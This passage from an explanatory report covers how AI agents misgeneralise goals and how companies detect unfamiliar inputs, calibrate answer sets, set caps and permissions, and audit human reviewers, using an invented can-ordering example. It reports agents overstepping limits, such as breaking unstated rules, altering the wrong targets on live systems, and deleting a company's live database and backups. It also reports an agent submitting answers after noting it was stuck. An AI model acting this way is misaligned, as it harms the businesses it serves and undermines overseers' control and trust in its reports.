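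For everyday use, Geirhos and colleagues recommend a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1903, which is to avoid explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one would do. Rats in one experiment seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. They were actually smelling the paint. By the same rule, when an agent orders surplus cans, a wrong number is a better explanation than that the agent has learned to pursue familiar labels, unless the surplus orders continue after someone corrects the number.

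### Recent tests for learned goals

Behavioural tests cover only the situations someone thinks to try. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that past behaviour is a limited guide to what an agent will do in unfamiliar conditions, and that understanding the agent's model of the world can improve predictions. Two works from 2026 describe methods for also examining the agent's internal workings.

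*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes SYMPOL, a method that trains an agent as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The researchers trained one on a small grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. They could detect the misgeneralised goal by reading the tree, without designing special test cases. After further training on varied layouts, the agent could handle goals and lava in random places, and its tree remained readable. The method might suit a small ordering system that learns its own rules, but it would not work for a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of weights.

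*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, which also contains the useless-key experiment, combines both approaches. Its agent, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal on a grid that it could see in full. The researchers mirrored and rotated the grids, and swapped the start and the goal. These changes did not significantly affect the agent's performance, so, unlike the CoinRun agents, it apparently was not relying on a fixed direction.

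The agent did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls. The third check can therefore mislead, since an agent may fail to reach a goal because the task is too hard, not because it is pursuing something else. The tests with keys showed a clearer bias. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the agent picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent on the same grids without a key, but with about 100 pairs of runs, that gap could easily be due to chance.

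The researchers then used probes, small programs trained to read particular facts from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the agent's own position and the goal's, and some of the moves the agent was planning. The agent's actions broadly fitted this map. This could help to separate a wrong belief from a wrong goal, because a move that looks senseless on the real grid may be reasonable given the agent's map. The results depended on when the activity was measured. It contained more of the map and longer plans before the model reasoned about its move, and more about the next step afterwards.

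A similar probe might show whether a shopkeeping agent internally represents that a sale will lose money before it grants the discount. Training this probe would be harder than training one to find a square on a grid, because researchers would need many sales with known costs. The probe would also show only that the information is present, so they would still have to change that information inside the agent and see whether the agent then refuses the discount.

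## Making agents stop, ask and stay within limits

Replaying an incident helps a company find the cause, but by then the cans are already in the warehouse. Other measures act while the agent is running, to handle the surprises that varied training didn't prevent. Software can detect unfamiliar inputs, the agent can abstain (decline to act and hand the case to a person), and fixed limits can keep a wrong action small.

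### Detecting an unfamiliar input

The simplest detector of unfamiliar inputs uses the probability that the classifier already assigns to its top class. Engineers run the classifier on familiar kinds of examples that it wasn't trained on and set a threshold that 95 per cent of them pass. In use, the software sends any input that scores below the threshold to a person.

*AOE* (2026) reports results for this method on small photographs. When a network had learned ten kinds of animals and vehicles, 48 per cent of images of similar but unknown things still passed the threshold, and the figure was 55 per cent when it had learned 100 kinds of things. The threshold is also set so that 5 per cent of familiar inputs fail. On a line that makes 20,000 cans a day, a person would have to check 1,000 of them.

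Other detectors measure how far an input lies from stored training examples, as many factory anomaly detectors do. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 versions of one image network that differed only in their training. A detector's score is the chance that it rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. When the network had classified the familiar image correctly, a detector based on the network's confidence scored 91 per cent, and one based on distance to the nearest stored examples scored 89. When the network had misclassified the familiar image, the confidence detector scored 68 per cent and the distance detector 84. Low confidence often means only that a familiar input is hard to classify, such as a dented can in the old colours.

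No detector was best for every network, and unfamiliar images that resembled familiar ones were the hardest to detect. Training that raised accuracy above the standard level tended to make detection slightly worse. Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors that use distances and similar statistics for networks with modern training, but some distance measures do badly. In *RankOOD* (2025), one scored 59 per cent on unfamiliar images that resembled familiar ones, against 80 per cent for plain confidence. Newer methods help most with obviously strange inputs. *OODD* (2025) reports 94 per cent on these, against 82 per cent for the nearest-example method, but no comparable gain on inputs that resemble familiar ones. A holiday can resembles the familiar cans, so a company would learn more by testing a few detectors on its own past packaging changes than from a published ranking.

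Detecting an unfamiliar can helps only if the system then stops and asks, instead of sending every such can to the reject bin. It should ask about the design rather than the individual can, because one answer could then cover the whole production run.

### Answer sets with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate. For a guarantee of 90 per cent, a small version works like this:

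1. Engineers set aside 99 examples with known answers that the model did not see in training. These are the calibration examples.
2. They give each one a score for how badly the model's output fits the right answer, such as one minus the probability that the model gave to it.
3. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new input, the software returns every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold.

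The agent acts on the answer if the set contains exactly one, and asks otherwise. With $n$ calibration examples and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.

The guarantee holds because, if the new example comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. The score therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. This is true even for a poor model, although its sets will be longer.

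The argument holds only if the old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would make no difference. A holiday label breaks this condition. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, so the set includes every class with a probability of at least 20 per cent. In the earlier example, the classifier gave the holiday can 88 per cent for "fault" and 12 per cent for "good product". The software would return only "fault", and the agent would have no reason to ask.

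How much of the guarantee survives depends on how different the new data are. *C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, bounds the loss by a distance between the calibration data and the new data. In its basic form, the bound is

$$\text{coverage} \geq 1 - \alpha - d,$$

where coverage is the share of sets that contain the right answer and $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event. If a fifth of the cans carry a label that no calibration example had, $d$ is at least 0.2 and the guarantee drops from 90 per cent to 70 at best. If every can carries it, $d$ is 1 and no guarantee remains. Actual coverage may be much better than the bound, as it was in *C-GRPO*'s own tests on mathematics and science questions.

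Conformal prediction can also fail badly on business data. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) trained 50 models for each of eight supply-chain tasks, such as predicting the payment terms or shipping conditions of an order. The models were trained on records from before February 2020, calibrated on records from February to July, and tested on later ones. All aimed at 90 per cent coverage. On the later records, coverage was only 12 to 22 per cent for three tasks and 73 to 87 per cent for four, while one stayed at 99.9 per cent.

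In at least two of the three worst tasks, the model relied mainly on the sales document's ID number, which is nearly always new on a new order. In the worst tasks, the answer sets shrank as coverage collapsed. A company that sent only large sets to a person for review would therefore have sent fewer when the model was mostly wrong. Standard tests for distribution shift flagged all eight tasks, so they could not show which ones would fail.

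A method that adjusts the threshold as errors become known recovered 48 to 72 percentage points of coverage in the three tasks. But in one task the sets grew to include 74 to 89 per cent of the 459 possible answers, and a planner cannot use a list of 340 candidates. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) proposes a different method, which also reduces the loss of coverage but makes the sets larger.

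### When asking is worth the cost

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's intended action is wrong, $C_{\text{error}}$ the cost of the mistake, and $C_{\text{ask}}$ the cost of asking, including the delay. Acting costs $p\,C_{\text{error}}$ on average. If the person always finds the right answer, asking costs $C_{\text{ask}}$. The agent should therefore ask when

$$p\,C_{\text{error}} > C_{\text{ask}}, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C_{\text{ask}}}{C_{\text{error}}}.$$

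If asking costs $20 and a mistaken production run costs $40,000, the agent should ask whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. For a $40 refund, the threshold is 50 per cent. For a $15 refund, the agent should not ask, because asking costs more than a mistaken refund would.

Estimating $p$ is difficult. For the production run, the agent must reliably tell a 0.01 per cent risk from a 0.1 per cent risk, and the classifiers above fall far short of this on unfamiliar inputs. Even on familiar inputs, a company would need about 6,000 correct decisions in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.05 per cent. At 50 production runs a year, that would take 120 years. Having a person confirm every large run is simpler and would cost $1,000 a year. Confidence scores are more useful for small, frequent decisions, where a company soon has enough cases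 to check them.

### An agent that asks after the mistake

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether asking for help could stop the CoinRun agent from running past the coin to the end of the level. They trained one agent in the usual way and a second, the mentor, with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next move. The researchers ran each method of deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels and compared methods that asked equally often.

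Asking always beat not asking, even when the agent asked rarely. But when the agent asked because it was unsure of its next move, it mostly did so at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin, and seldom when it met the coin in the middle of a level. An anomaly detector that monitored the screen or the agent's internal activity did somewhat better. Asking at random clearly beat the methods based on uncertainty and roughly matched the anomaly detectors, probably because random requests also come early in a level, before the mistake.

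To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs in the test levels to decide when to call the mentor. Both did far better than every other method. The one that saw the screen asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other saw only the first agent's internal activity, and asked more often without the coin (13.4 per cent) than with it (6.1 per cent). It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the first agent's internal activity probably did not represent the coin, which also suggests that the classic CoinRun failure is partly a failure of perception. A company cannot train its detector on surprises that have not happened yet, but it can use a detector that looks at the original input, because an agent's uncertainty won't reflect anything the agent has learned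 to ignore.

### Do language-model agents ask when they should?

Language-model agents can ask questions in words. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. A database task might ask for "quick pit stops" in a motor race without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague, which gave a missing fact only when asked about it. The table shows results for the database tasks, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

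| Model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Missing facts it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |

No model solved more than 10 per cent of the programming tasks when it had to ask. The researchers chose tasks that models could rarely solve by guessing, so these figures overstate the damage in ordinary work, where a guess is often right. Claude sometimes wrote that it was stuck but submitted its answer anyway.

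Asking everything at the start would not have solved the problem. When Claude could read the database task but not explore the database, it asked about only 11 per cent of the missing facts. Training a smaller model with a reward for each relevant question and penalties for irrelevant ones helped it ask better questions and solve more tasks. Training on either database or programming tasks also improved its questions about the other.

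Newer models still rarely ask about rules. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 computer tasks with complete or incomplete instructions. With complete instructions, the agents finished the task in 77.0 per cent of runs and kept to the rules in 98.7 per cent. When the instructions left out the rules, such as a ban on opening protected files, the agents finished the task in 77.5 per cent of runs and kept to the rules in 4.7 per cent, but never did both in the same run.

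Even when the instructions mentioned the rules, but unclearly, the agents broke them in more than half of the runs. A manager who checked only whether the work was finished would not have noticed the broken rules. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions the agents did ask would have raised the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2 per cent when the rules were missing.

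How often an agent asked depended more on the software connecting the model to its tools than on the model itself. Agents asked in 26.6 per cent of the incomplete tasks with one such program, and in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent with the other three. A company that can't retrain its model can still choose or change this software.

Agents also seem to give little weight to how much harm a mistake could do, which is half of the ask-or-act rule. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents 2,208 versions of routine maintenance requests, such as deleting an old branch of a project. The versions differed in whether they named the exact target or only "the old one", and in whether they concerned a contained test system or a shared live system where a mistake would spread and be impossible to undo. Higher stakes barely made the agents less likely to act. In 55.8 to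 67.8 per cent of the runs where an agent acted, depending on the agent, it changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary.

Telling a model to ask more often can make it ask too many questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models given only such an instruction either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. Unnecessary questions can also waste the user's effort and fill the model's input with irrelevant information (*Asking What Matters*, 2026).

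### Caps and matching counts

A limit on actions works even when the agent is confident and wrong. In the five-day example, software that missed every holiday can ordered 300,000 cans while customers bought 100,000. Here is the same example with a cap of 40,000 cans a day:

| Day | Order without a cap | Order with the cap | Surplus so far with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
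| 2 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |

Orders now total 180,000, and the surplus falls from 200,000 to 80,000. If $M$ is the cap and $d$ is daily sales, the surplus grows by $M - d$ a day once orders reach the cap, so it no longer accelerates. The software still has the wrong stock figure, so it will add 20,000 surplus cans every day until somebody corrects the figure.

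A lower cap would slow the growth of the surplus further but also block legitimate orders. If a real holiday rush raised sales to 60,000 cans a day, the cap of 40,000 would leave the company 20,000 short each day once its stock ran out. The cap should therefore trigger a question rather than silently trim the order. In the example, the question would come on the third evening, when the software tries to order 60,000 cans. The cap also has to apply to the day's total, or the agent could exceed it with several smaller orders.

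Comparing the units produced with the units received would catch the error a day earlier. Suppose the software holds all new orders when the two counts differ by more than 2 per cent, a margin that allows for breakage. The first 20,000 holiday cans arrive on the second day, but the warehouse records none of them, so the software holds that evening's order for 40,000 cans and alerts a person. At that point the company has ordered only 20,000 cans and has no surplus.

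A late lorry would trigger the same alarm. In this example a false alarm would do little harm, because the warehouse holds 80,000 cans, enough for four days of sales, and the company can wait a day for an answer. A company that keeps only a day's stock would have less time. The example and its figures are invented, and published trials of such controls on AI ordering agents are hard to find.

### Permissions, reversible actions and procedures

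A cap limits how much an agent can do, and a permission limits what it can act on. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which provides software to car-rental businesses. An agent was reportedly working on a task in a test system when it deleted the company's live database and its backups. The instruction did not confine it to the test system. A permission limited to the test system would have prevented the deletion however the agent understood the instruction.

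The lost backups matter because an action is reversible only if the agent can't also destroy the means of reversing it. Reversibility lowers the cost of an error, which changes the ask-or-act rule. If the factory holds each order overnight and cancelling it costs $400 instead of $40,000, the threshold for asking rises from 0.05 to 5 per cent. But this works only if something checks the order during the night. If nobody notices the error until January, the company still bears the full cost, even though it could have cancelled the order in November.

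Project Vend provides some support for required procedures, since Anthropic credited compulsory price and delivery checks with much of the improvement. Companies also add reviews after failures. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes several serious outages of Amazon's shopping site within one week in March 2026, one lasting six hours. Amazon said only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that an engineer had followed wrong advice an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon then required more reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI help. Wharton gives no figures on whether this reduced outages. If Amazon's explanation is right, an engineer already stood between the agent and the website but trusted the agent's advice.

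### Reviewers who approve by habit

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 93 per cent of its permission requests, according to an Anthropic figure that Ji and colleagues cite. Anthropic gave "approval fatigue" as a reason for introducing a mode with fewer requests. The 93 per cent figure doesn't show how many approvals were careless, since most of the requests may have been fine. If one production order in 2,000 were wrong, a reviewer who approved every order without reading it would be right 99.95 per cent of the time.

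The ask-or-act rule assumed a person who always finds the right answer. If the reviewer catches only a share $k$ of the errors, and never refuses a correct order, asking prevents an average loss of $k\,p\,C_{\text{error}}$, and the rule becomes

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{ask}}}{k\,C_{\text{error}}}.$$

The threshold for the production run doubles to 0.1 per cent if $k$ is one half and rises to 0.5 per cent if $k$ is one tenth. The share probably also depends on the number of requests, since someone who sees 200 a day will read each one less carefully than someone who sees two. If so, asking about more cases can let more errors through.

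Having a second AI agent do the reviews avoids human fatigue, but that agent can repeat the first one's mistakes, as the lenient AI chief executive did in Project Vend.

A company can measure $k$ by occasionally adding deliberately wrong orders to the queue and counting how many the reviewer stops. Some should resemble the third order in the uncapped example, which a reviewer can catch only by checking information outside the ordering system.
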